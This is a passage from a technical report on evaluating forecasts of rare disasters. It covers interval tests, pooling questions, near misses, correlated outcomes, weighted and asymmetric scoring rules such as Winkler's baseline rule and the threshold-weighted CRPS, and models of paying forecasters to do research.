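*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows why for forecasts of ranges, such as an interval that should contain 99% of outcomes. If an outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in the intervals' widths, which is known beforehand. Only misses help show which forecaster is better, so Coelho concludes that the number of misses is the effective sample size. In simulations with intervals that were somewhat too narrow or too wide, Coelho's test typically needed between 126 and 237 misses to detect the error, whether the intervals were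 supposed to miss 20% of outcomes or 0.5%. Rarer misses took more rounds to collect, just as rarer events require more questions here.

The Diebold-Mariano test, the usual tool for such comparisons, divides the average lead by an estimate of how much the lead varies. During a quiet run the lead hardly varies, so even a tiny lead comes out as highly significant. Coelho simulated two equally good forecasters over 250 rounds at the 99% level. The one with narrower intervals came out significantly better in 12% of simulations, when the correct rate was 2.5%. The error rate was more than double the correct rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses. Resampling the data to estimate how the test behaves removed most of the problem.

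The same thing happens in an extreme form with yes-or-no questions. After 1,000 questions without a disaster, the understater leads by 0.0009 log points on every question, with no variation. A test that divides by the variation would make this look like overwhelming proof, but the evidence favors the understater by only 2.5 to 1. Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold-Mariano test as a possible way to handle earthquakes that cluster, but Coelho's results are a reason for caution if the earthquakes are few.

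Coelho also found signs of the problem in real data, using six standard models that forecast losses on seven stock indices. In 250-day windows with forecasts at the 97.5% level, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

### Pooling many rare-event questions

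A company that asks one question a year would need about 11,000 years to compare its two advisers by log score. It could instead ask them about thousands of unlikely events at once, such as dam failures, bank collapses and factory explosions.

The probabilities don't have to be equal. Under the log score, an adviser who always reports a tenth of the true risk falls behind by two standard deviations once the true probabilities add up to about 11, and the mix of probabilities hardly matters if they are small. The mix matters a great deal under the Brier score. Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions at 1 in 1,000 and 100 questions at 1 in 10, so that each group should produce 10 events. Each group accounts for about half of the expected difference between the advisers under the log score, but the 100 questions at 1 in 10 account for 99% of it under the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025)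 similarly complain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate.

Pooling questions measures an adviser's average error across them, so it only helps the company if the adviser's skill is similar from one subject to another. An adviser may know a lot about dams and very little about pandemics. Even a correct total can hide large errors. Suppose half the questions have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and half have a risk of 19 in 10,000. An adviser who says 1 in 1,000 every time will get the expected number of disasters right but the risk wrong on every question. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that language models' good performance on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

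If advisers choose which questions to answer, they can also improve their scores by choosing easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by standardizing Brier scores within each question, subtracting the average score on that question and dividing by the standard deviation across forecasters. This may work for ordinary questions, but it would work very badly for questions about rare events. With two forecasters on a question, standardizing always gives them equal and opposite scores, however small the original gap. The understater wins 999 questions in 1,000 and loses the other by the same margin, so no number of questions will put the accurate forecaster ahead.

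### Scoring near misses instead

Another way to get more outcomes is to score forecasts of a more common event that precedes the disaster. Suppose every disaster begins as a near miss, 1 question in 10 produces a near miss, and 1 near miss in 100 turns into a disaster. The chance of disaster is still 1 in 1,000. But if one adviser correctly puts the chance of a near miss at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 100, it takes about 100 questions to tell them apart under the log score and about 180 under the Brier score.

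Coelho's interval forecasts show that forecasting methods are much easier to tell apart when the events are more common. Coelho's test separated 70% of 105 pairs of methods when the intervals were supposed to miss 20% of outcomes, but only 18% of 105 pairs when they were supposed to miss 1%. However, a method that predicts ordinary misses well can still predict extreme ones badly.

Near misses have the same limitation. They test an adviser's estimate of how often near misses happen, but not of how often one becomes a disaster. Two advisers could agree that 1 question in 10 will produce a near miss, while one thinks that 1 near miss in 100 becomes a disaster and the other thinks 1 in 1,000. They would get identical scores on near misses even though their estimates of the probability of disaster differ tenfold. To test by log score their estimates of how often near misses become disasters,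 the company needs about 1,070 near misses. That takes about 10,700 questions, almost exactly as many as it needed without the near misses.

So scoring near misses saves time only if the company already knows the link between near misses and disasters from other evidence, such as engineering tests, and if that link stays the same. The link may change, because a company that studies its near misses and fixes their causes may make the next one less likely to turn into a disaster. Or the company may add a safeguard that stops small failures but not large ones, making near misses rarer but barely changing the risk of disaster.

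### Disasters with a common cause

All these numbers apply only if the outcomes are independent. If one earthquake would destroy a hundred factories, a hundred questions about those factories count as one question when comparing forecasters.

Frongillo and colleagues make this point with blocks of perfectly correlated events. If m events fall into blocks of b, and the events in each block either all happen or all don't, there are only m/b separate events. For the company, 11,000 questions in blocks of 100 count as 110 separate events, so there is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens and the understater wins. The company would need 1.1 million questions to get 11,000 separate outcomes.

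They also analyse a contest in which each event may depend strongly on a limited block of others and only slightly on the rest. Under their assumptions, the number of events that suffices for their guarantee grows with the square of the block size, so blocks of 100 raise it 10,000-fold. A particular contest might need fewer.

Even a very slight correlation between outcomes can make the comparison unreliable if it runs through the whole set. When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the average score over n questions has the same variance as the average over n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.001, then when one disaster happens, the chance of any other rises from 1 in 1,000 to only 2 in 1,000. Yet 11,000 questions then count as only about 917 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1,000, so the accurate forecaster's mean lead never reaches two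 standard deviations, however many questions the company asks.

Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which every event has the same chance, either 1/4 or 3/4, and nobody knows which. The best forecast for each event is 1/2. But over a long series, someone who always says 1/2 will look worse than a rival who always says 1/4 or always says 3/4 and happens to be right. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that no contest design can find the most accurate forecaster under every pattern of dependence, even with unlimited questions. The paper's own design can do so in the long run when events are independent.

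Forecasters can exploit a common cause deliberately. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up and has to forecast American politics in 2025. If they pick one winner and base every forecast on that guess, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of ranking first than someone who reports honest probabilities. The gamble is safer with disasters. If a thousand questions all depend on one cause with a 1 in 1,000 chance, an adviser who ignores it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of looking right.

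A correlation of 0.001 can arise from a hidden weakness that all the factories share, such as a flaw in a component they all use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weakness exists. If it does, each factory has a 2 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and if it doesn't, none has any. An adviser who doesn't know which is true should say 1 in 1,000 for each factory. But half the time there is no weakness, so no disaster ever happens and the understater stays ahead for as long as the company keeps asking.

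## Mathematical analysis: what weighted and asymmetric rules change

A client who thinks the Brier and log scores penalize errors about small risks too lightly can design another rule with a different weight function. The new rule can penalize understatement more than overstatement, or penalize a tenfold error as heavily at 1 in a million as at 1 in 1,000. This changes which errors an adviser will take care to avoid, but it does much less to help the client tell which adviser is right.

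### Building a rule from its weights

In 1989 Schervish proved that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a weight function. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, restate the theorem in a form that works as a recipe. The client picks a function w(t) that is never negative, and an adviser who reports q then earns

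score if the event happens = −∫ (1 − t) × w(t) dt, for t between q and 1

score if it does not = −∫ t × w(t) dt, for t between 0 and q

Setting w(t) = 2 gives −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives ln q and ln(1 − q), the log score.

The recipe always produces a proper rule because of how the two scores change as the report rises. A slightly higher report improves the first score at the rate (1 − q) × w(q) and worsens the second at the rate q × w(q). An adviser who believes p therefore expects to gain at the rate

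p(1 − q)w(q) − (1 − p)q × w(q) = (p − q) × w(q)

The derivative of the expected score with respect to the report is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above. The weight function sets how steeply the expected score falls away from the honest report, but doesn't change where it peaks. If the weight is zero over some range, errors within that range don't lower the expected score, so the rule is no longer strictly proper.

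Buja and colleagues describe each decision threshold t by the costs of the two possible mistakes, where a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. The company with the $3 million safeguard has a threshold of 0.0003, so a miss costs it about 3,300 times as much as a false alarm.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, illustrate this with a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his equipment or his life, so he stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%. A restaurant owner, who loses more from a false alarm, cuts staff only if it is above 75%. If the right probability is 50%, a forecast of 30% changes neither decision. If the right probability is 30%, the fisherman wrongly goes out after a forecast of 20%. A rule for fishermen should therefore put its weight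 near 25%, and one for restaurants near 75%. Elliott and colleagues point out that whoever picks the rule favours some decision makers over others.

Buja and colleagues give the Brier score a weight of 1, and so do Merkle and Steyvers in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. That is half the value used here. In the recipe, a weight of 1 produces half the Brier score, and Elliott and colleagues list it as half the Brier score.

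### The beta family and the price of concentration

Buja and colleagues propose a family of weight functions with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

They modelled it on the beta distribution. Setting both numbers to 1 gives half the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Setting both to −½ gives a rule they derived from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. As both numbers grow together without limit, the rule approaches one that depends only on whether the report was on the right side of 50%.

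When α and β are positive, the weight centres on c = α/(α + β), which is the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. Merkle and Steyvers suggest that a client fix c first. The client then chooses the sum α + β according to how sure they are about c, since a larger sum concentrates the weight more tightly around it. The company could set c to 0.0003 by choosing α and β in the ratio 3 to 9,997.

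Concentrating the weight in a narrow range leaves little incentive for accuracy far outside it. Merkle and Steyvers give the example of α = 30 and β = 90, which centres the weight on 25%. The weight is above zero everywhere between 0 and 1, so the rule is strictly proper. But a forecaster who always says 85% gets practically the same score as one who always says 50%, and Merkle and Steyvers call the rule "practically non-strict". The weight at 1 in 1,000 is more than 50 orders of magnitude smaller than the weight at 25%, so under this rule an adviser has no practical reason to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from zero.

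Moving the centre to 1 in 1,000 solves only part of the problem. With α = 30 and β = 29,970, nearly all the weight is between 0.0005 and 0.0015. On a scale where the worst possible score is about −1, an adviser who believes 0.001 then loses about 0.00007 by reporting 1 in 10,000, and almost exactly the same by reporting zero, 1 in 100 or 50%. The score depends on whether the reported risk is above or below roughly 1 in 1,000, and barely on how far above or below. That may suit a company that has a single decision to make and knows its costs precisely, but it is a poor choice for a client who wants to know the size of the risk, or who may face a different decision next year.

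Buja and colleagues proposed tailoring a rule in this way for statistical models. A model that is too simple can't fit every probability well, and the weights determine where it fits best. Buja and colleagues expected the largest benefit for linear models, and less for flexible ones. Elliott and colleagues show why with a mathematical example. Given enough data, the choice of weights in a strictly proper rule matters only if the model can't describe the true probabilities. Similarly, the weights don't affect what a perfectly informed human adviser would say, but they give an adviser with limited time a reason to focus on avoiding certain errors.

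### Scoring against a baseline

*Evaluating Probabilities* (Winkler, 1994) considered asymmetry for a different reason. Under the rules then in use, an honest forecaster's expected score was always lowest at a probability of one-half, which made scores from different places hard to compare. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 50% every day in a town where it rains on half of all days averages −0.25. One who says 2% every day in a desert where it rains on 2% of days averages −0.02 without showing any more skill.

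Winkler's asymmetric rules move the low point to a baseline b, the probability a forecaster could state without skill. The quadratic version is

score = [(b − x)² − (q − x)²] / T

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The divisor T is b² for a report below the baseline and (1 − b)² for a report at or above it. A forecaster who repeats the baseline scores zero whatever happens, and one who is certain and right scores 1. Winkler applied this rule to a large set of precipitation forecasts from the US National Weather Service, a natural use for it because the baseline chance of rain varies with the place and the season.

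The rule's weight function is a step function, equal to 2/b² below the baseline b and 2/(1 − b)² above it. With a baseline of 0.001, the weight is 2 million below the baseline and almost exactly 2, the Brier score's weight, above it. The table shows the effect on an adviser who believes the baseline of 0.001 is correct.

| Report | Score if there is no disaster | Score if there is a disaster | Expected cost |
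|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1,999 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | −1,799 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1 | −0.010 | 0.188 | 0.0098 |

A tenfold understatement now lowers the expected score by 0.81, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1. That is a million times the penalty under the Brier score. An adviser who would rather seem cautious can still overstate the risk as 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10, and lose very little.

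The rule also gives little reward for warnings. Suppose the adviser finds that the risk is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the baseline. Reporting this instead of the baseline raises the expected score by 0.81. If the adviser finds that the risk is 1 in 100, ten times the baseline, reporting it raises the expected score by only 0.00008. The rule therefore rewards a tenfold reassurance about 10,000 times as much as a tenfold warning, though a client worried about disasters would presumably want the warning rewarded more.

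The client can correct this by setting b higher than the probability it expects. With b at 0.01, an adviser who finds that the risk has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises their expected score by 0.81 by reporting the change. But the weight is constant below 0.01, so in that range the rule, like the Brier score, penalizes understating a risk by a given factor much less than overstating it by the same factor. For an adviser who believes the probability is 0.001, a tenfold understatement lowers the expected score by 0.0081 and a tenfold overstatement lowers it by 0.81. Also, b is no longer a baseline in Winkler's sense, so a score of zero no longer means an absence of skill.

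Adding a baseline to a rule doesn't always change which errors matter. Merkle and Steyvers describe two other families of rules with a baseline, the power and pseudospherical families. At the setting where the power family reproduces the quadratic rule, the baseline only rescales the score, so forecasters rank the same whatever baseline the client picks.

### A rule that prices factor errors equally

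A client who cares about relative errors would want a tenfold error to carry the same penalty whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Only one weight function does this, up to a constant multiple.

Consider an adviser whose report is wrong by a small fraction ε, so that q = p(1 + ε). The approximate cost is half of w(p) times the squared error, or ½ × w(p) × p² × ε². For this to be the same at every p, w(p) × p² must be constant. The simplest choice is

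w(t) = 1/t²

The second integral in the recipe is infinite for this weight, but its slopes still determine the rule. The score must rise at the rate (1 − q)/q² if the event happens and fall at the rate 1/q if it doesn't, which gives

score if the event happens = −(1/q + ln q)

score if it does not = −ln q

For an adviser who believes p and reports q, the expected cost is exactly

cost = p/q − 1 − ln(p/q)

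This depends only on the ratio of p to q, so the property also holds for large errors. The penalty is always 6.70 for a report ten times too low and 1.40 for one ten times too high. Under the log score, when p is small, the corresponding penalties are about 1.40p and 6.70p. The equal-factor rule therefore reverses the log score's asymmetry and keeps the penalty from shrinking as the event becomes rarer.

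The table compares it with three other rules for a belief of 0.001. The units differ from row to row, so only the last two columns can be compared across rules.

| Rule | Weight near zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Low error's cost divided by high error's | Cost of a tenfold error when the event is 10 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Constant | 0.00000081 | 0.000081 | 0.01 | 100 times smaller |
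| Log | 1/t | 0.0014 | 0.0067 | 0.21 | 10 times smaller |
| Boosting | ½ × 1/t^1.5 | 0.0468 | 0.0471 | 0.99 | About 3 times smaller |
| Equal-factor | 1/t² | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 | Unchanged |

The boosting rule gives a score of −√((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and −√(q/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. For small probabilities, the expected penalty is about the same for a report ten times too low as for one ten times too high. Buja and colleagues consider the rule's heavy emphasis on extreme probabilities a drawback, and suspect that boosting works well in spite of it. But they were thinking of ordinary classification, where few users care about the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

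Elliott and colleagues construct an asymmetric rule with weight 1/t for people who fear misses far more than false alarms. The score is ln q − q + 1 if the event happens and −q if it doesn't. At small probabilities, this rule penalizes misreporting almost exactly as the log score does, even though it seems better suited to catastrophes, because the log score's weight is also close to 1/t near zero. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat probabilities near 1.

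The equal-factor rule has a serious practical defect, because both the reward and the penalty grow without limit as the report approaches zero. An adviser who reports 0.001 earns 6.9 if there is no disaster and loses 993 if there is one. For a report of 1 in a million, the figures are 13.8 and about a million. The penalty grows faster than the reward, so honesty is still best for an adviser who would really pay it. An adviser who could go bankrupt or disappear would do best to report the smallest number the client accepts.

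Buja and colleagues show that rewards in the beta family have an upper limit only if α and β are both greater than −1. The weight 1/t² corresponds to α = −1 and β = 1, so it falls just outside that range. In 2005 they knew of no proposed rule with unlimited rewards, although the log and boosting rules have unlimited penalties.

A client can get close to equal pricing without unlimited rewards. With a weight of 1/t^1.9, rewards have a ceiling, and the cost of a tenfold error falls by only about a fifth each time the event becomes ten times rarer. The client could also keep the weight of 1/t² and refuse reports below 1 in a million. Under either change, a strong incentive still requires penalties larger than an ordinary adviser could pay, because understating the risk never lowers the payment when nothing happens. Suppose an adviser believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, and the client wants a tenfold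 understatement to cost the adviser $1,000 on average. The adviser must then lose at least $1 million more in a disaster than after an honest report. The actual difference is about $2.2 million under the Brier score, $1.6 million under the log score and $1.3 million under the equal-factor rule.

### Whether weighting adds information

The equal-factor rule gives the adviser a much stronger reason to avoid understatement, relative to overstatement. To test whether it also makes bad advisers easier to spot, suppose two advisers answer 3,000 independent questions that all have the same true probability. One always says 0.001 and the other always 0.0001.

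When each adviser gives the same forecast on every question, the weight function affects the ranking only by moving the cut-off. The higher forecast wins if the share of questions that end in disaster is above this cut-off, which is the average of the thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001, weighted by w(t). Under the log score, the cut-off is 0.00039, or 1.2 disasters in 3,000 questions, so the adviser who says 0.001 needs two disasters to finish first. Under the equal-factor rule, it is 0.00026, or 0.8 disasters, so that adviser needs only one.

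| Rule | Disasters needed for 0.001 to rank first | Right adviser wins if 0.001 is true | Wrong adviser wins if 0.0001 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-factor, boosting | 1 | 95% | 26% |
| Log, Brier | 2 | 80% | 4% |
| Weight packed just below 0.001 | 3 | 58% | 0.4% |

The equal-factor rule favors the more worried adviser more often than the log score does, whether or not that adviser is right. If the true probability is 0.001, it picks the right adviser 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the log score. But if the true probability is 0.0001, it picks the wrong adviser 26% of the time, compared with 4% for the log score.

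These three rows cover every strictly proper rule, because the cut-off under any such rule corresponds to between 0.3 and 3 disasters. The client can therefore require one, two or three disasters before ranking the higher forecast first. A client who thinks it far worse to trust an adviser who understates the risk than one who overstates it may reasonably choose to require one, but could make the same choice by counting disasters, without a new scoring rule.

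If the client considers both mistakes equally bad, the log score does best, because the chances of the two mistakes add up to 24%, compared with 31% under the equal-factor rule and 43% in the last row. Under the log score, the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened always ranks first. Choosing between two hypotheses this way is known to minimize the sum of the two error rates.

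The same tradeoff appears with larger sets of questions. If the true probability is 0.001, the accurate adviser's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 7,200 questions under the equal-factor rule, compared with 10,800 under the log score. If the true probability is 0.0001, the order reverses, and the equal-factor rule needs about 16,500 questions while the log score needs 4,700. Under every rule, the number of questions needed still grows in proportion to 1/p as the events become rarer.

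### When disasters differ in size

The weights so far apply to the probability of a single yes-or-no event. Many disasters also vary in size, so the client may want the adviser to state a probability for every possible flood level, temperature or financial loss. A standard proper rule for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each level z, it treats "the outcome is above z" as a yes-or-no event and calculates the Brier score of the forecast probability of that event, then adds up the scores over all levels.

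A client who cares only about disasters may be tempted to score the forecasts only on the days when disaster struck. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, argue that the public usually judges forecasters in this way. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. (Higher courts later cleared the scientists.)

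Scoring forecasts only when a disaster happens is improper, because the forecaster then does best to always predict one. Giving disasters extra weight is also improper. If a client multiplies the Brier score by 1,000 whenever a disaster happens, an adviser who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 does best to report about 50%. For forecasts of a disaster's size, Lerch and colleagues cite a general result by Gneiting and Ranjan. If the client multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best to multiply their honest probability density by that weight and rescale it to total 1.

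Lerch and colleagues simulated the consequences using outcomes that follow a standard normal distribution and are partly predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS, written as a reward, and a weighted version that counts only levels above 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed.

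| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only outcomes above 1.64 | All outcomes, with weight on levels above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.46 | −0.96 | −0.018 |
| Unconditional | −0.57 | −1.48 | −0.019 |
| Extremist | −2.05 | −0.79 | −0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but gets the best score on the extreme outcomes. This advantage disappears when the perfect forecaster can predict most of the variation in outcomes.

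Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters and volatility estimate changed over time performed best. In roughly the most extreme tenth of quarters, a simpler model with constant volatility appeared to perform best.

### Proper rules for the tail

The last column of the table uses the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives the right ranking. It keeps every case but multiplies the Brier score at each level z by a weight, such as 1 for levels above a chosen threshold and 0 for levels below it. A forecaster who gives a high probability to a flood that never comes still loses points.

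*Beyond the record* (2026) applies this method to AI weather forecasts, with the existing temperature record as the threshold. It moves all the forecast probability below the record up to the record. If a forecast gives a large chance to a new record and the temperature falls short, the forecaster loses points for all the probability above the record. The loss is the same however far short the temperature falls, because the score does not depend on differences below the record. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare an AI model with a physics-based one on heavy rain.

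A client can instead weight parts of the forecast distribution, such as its top 1%. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) calls this generally less useful. The top 1% of one forecaster's distribution may begin at 35°C and another's at 45°C, but forecast users care about particular temperatures.

Threshold weighting leaves the incentive weak. At each level, the threshold-weighted CRPS is still a Brier score, with the same tiny penalty for understating a small chance. The client has removed the ordinary levels from the score, but the penalties for the remaining errors are in the same proportion to one another as before.

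The censored likelihood score, a weighted version of the log score, deals with this better. If the outcome is below the threshold, the forecaster's score is the log of the probability they gave to that range. If it is above, their score is the log of the probability density they gave to the exact outcome. That density is the probability of exceeding the threshold multiplied by the density of the outcome given that it exceeds the threshold. The score is therefore an ordinary log score for whether a disaster happens, plus another for its size if it does. The related conditional likelihood score keeps only the part for size. Under it, a forecaster who gives a disaster a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores the same as one who says 1 in a million, provided they agree about how large a disaster would be.

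With a sharp threshold, the censored likelihood and the threshold-weighted CRPS are proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* suggests weights that rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) trains models on weighted scores with some of the unweighted score added to make the rule strictly proper again. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to extend threshold weighting to a much larger class of scores, including those for outcomes with several dimensions.

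### Weighted rules in statistical tests

Lerch and colleagues also asked whether weighted rules help a statistical test find the better of two forecasts. In one simulation, the truth was a standard normal distribution and the rival forecast was a Student t distribution with the same mean and variance but fatter tails. They moved the threshold further into the tail and enlarged the sample so that it always contained about five outcomes beyond the threshold, which took 3,704 outcomes at the most extreme threshold. Tests with the weighted rules became more powerful as the threshold moved outward, but in the far tail, tests with the unweighted log score on the same samples were more powerful still.

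The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains why. When one of two fully specified distributions is the truth, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate uses the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to all the data. The difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of this ratio, whereas a weighted rule discards some of the data.

The lemma doesn't apply if both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues tried that case with samples of 100, using a light-tailed distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution and an equal mixture of the two. When the light-tailed distribution was the truth, tests based on the weighted CRPS and censored likelihood favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the heavy-tailed distribution was the truth, a higher threshold made the same tests favor the mixture less often and the worse, light-tailed forecast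 more often.

Both results occur because, once the threshold is higher than anything in the sample, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put beyond it, and the forecaster who put less there scores better. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this also explains the apparent success in the first case. They add that unweighted rules avoid the problem because those rules have no threshold. That is fair for forecasts of size, where ordinary outcomes can reveal a bad forecast. But for a yes-or-no question about a disaster, unweighted rules also give the lower forecast a better score until a disaster happens.

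Even when forecasts are about the size of an event, ordinary outcomes help only if they are informative about extreme ones. For example, two advisers can agree about every flood below 10 metres and disagree completely about higher floods.

### What scores cannot detect about the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a stronger limit for properties such as the extreme value index, a number that describes how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger. A high index means that enormous losses remain fairly plausible. No scoring rule can make an honest report of this index the unique best report.

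Their argument depends on how the index behaves when a forecaster is unsure which model is right. Suppose an adviser thinks losses follow either a light-tailed model with an index of 0 or a heavy-tailed model with an index of 0.5. If the heavy-tailed model has any chance of being right, it accounts for the largest losses, so the adviser's overall index is 0.5. An honest adviser should therefore report 0.5 even if that chance is one in a billion, and 0 only if it is zero.

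No score can always favor the honest report when the choice is between 0.5 and 0. The expected score for reporting 0.5 minus the expected score for reporting 0 changes linearly with the chance of the heavy-tailed model. If the score favors the honest report at both extremes, this difference is negative when the chance is 0 and positive when it is 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, the two reports have the same expected score, even though only 0.5 is honest.

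Asking for the whole distribution instead of the index doesn't fully solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score under a proper rule, however much their tails differ. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates AI models that predict distributions from tables of data, repeats this warning.

The result concerns the shape of the tail at its extreme end, so a client can still score simpler questions. Any strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events can elicit the chance that losses exceed $10 billion. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases can't be scored on its own, but it can be if the adviser also reports the loss level at which the worst 1% begins.

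## Economic models: paying forecasters to investigate and advise

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the adviser already has a belief and the scoring rule only has to get them to report it. But forming a belief worth reporting can take inspections, simulations and interviews, which somebody has to pay for. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) credits Kent Osband's 1989 paper *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* with first treating scoring rules as a way to motivate forecasters to seek information, and Robert Clemen returned to the idea in 2002. Like the analyst considering a study, the forecaster in these models does more research only if the expected gain in score exceeds the cost.

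### Buying coin flips

Neyman and colleagues represent research as practice flips of a biased coin. Tomorrow someone will flip the coin once, and a scoring rule will pay the expert according to the probability they gave to heads. Today the expert can flip the same coin as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip. At the start, the expert thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n flips and k heads, their estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so an expert who has seen 98 tails and no heads says 1%. (Neyman later made the model a chapter of his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.)

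Weather forecasters do something similar when they run a simulation between 5 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. Each run takes computing time, and if a flood has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, even 100 runs will usually include no flood.

To see when the expert stops, suppose their current estimate is q. One more flip will move the estimate up or down, and the two possible new estimates are 1/(n + 3) apart. The variance of the movement is therefore q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². The expected gain in score is about half the weight function times this variance, just as the expected cost of a small misreport is half the weight function times the squared error. The expert keeps flipping as long as this gain exceeds c. Once the estimate has settled near the true probability p, that means stopping after about

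n ≈ √[p(1 − p) × w(p) / (2c)]

flips. Neyman and colleagues write R″(p) for w(p). They also prove that an expert who plans many flips ahead makes only slightly more of them than one who considers just the next flip.

Suppose the expert gives up a millionth of a point for each flip. The version of the quadratic score that Neyman and colleagues use is twice the Brier score plus a constant, so its weight is 4 at every probability. The log score's weight is also 4 at a probability of 50%, so the two scores give the expert the same incentive there.

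| True probability of heads | Flips under log | Heads expected | Flips under quadratic | Heads expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 707 | 354 | 707 | 354 |
| 0.1 | 707 | 71 | 424 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 707 | 7 | 141 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 707 | 0.7 | 45 | 0.04 |

Under the log score, the formula gives 707 flips for every coin, because the weight is inversely proportional to p(1 − p). That is plenty for a fair coin, but a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads has about an even chance of showing no heads in 707 flips.

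To see ten heads on average from such a coin, the expert would need 10,000 flips. The number of flips grows only with the square root of the stakes, so the client would have to multiply the payments by 200 under the log score and by about 50,000 under the quadratic. (Under the equal-factor rule, the formula gives about 22,000 flips with no increase, but that rule's penalties have no limit.)

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Neyman and colleagues prove their formula only for probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1, and when c is a millionth, the proof doesn't cover probabilities below about 3%. For rarer events, the expert usually stops before the estimate has settled near p. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and every flip comes up tails. Under the quadratic score, the expert stops after 123 flips, instead of the 45 the formula predicts, and reports 1 in 125,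 eight times the true risk. Under the log score, they stop after about 620 flips and report about 1 in 620. The log score still leads to about 5 times as much research as the quadratic score, but the formula predicts 16 times as much.

The expert's starting belief matters too. An expert who begins by thinking all probabilities are equally likely sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000 or less, so they learn a lot from the first few tails. Real advisers often begin with a low estimate. An expert who already says 1 in 1,000, and is as confident as if they had seen 998 tails in a row, wouldn't pay for even one flip under either score.

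### The rule that minimizes average error

Neyman and colleagues also ask which rule gets the most accurate estimates out of the expert. They first rescale every rule so that a report of 50% earns zero and an expert who knew each coin's exact probability would average 1 point. Then they calculate an "incentivization index":

index = ∫ [t(1 − t) / w(t)]^(1/4) dt, for t between 0 and 1

If the cost c of each flip is low enough, a rule with a lower index leads to a smaller average error. The index is 0.279 for the quadratic score, 0.260 for the log score and 0.255 for the boosting rule from the previous section. Neyman and colleagues derive the best possible rule, which has an index of 0.253. It reduces the average error by about 9% compared with the quadratic score and 3% compared with the log score. The average error is proportional to the fourth root of c, so halving the error requires reducing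 the cost of a flip by a factor of 16.

They checked these predictions by simulating 100,000 experts for each setting. At a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the experts averaged 135 flips under the quadratic score, 157 under the log score and 193 under the best rule. Their average errors were within 1% of the predictions. When flips were so expensive that the experts made only two or three, the errors were 8% to 16% larger than predicted.

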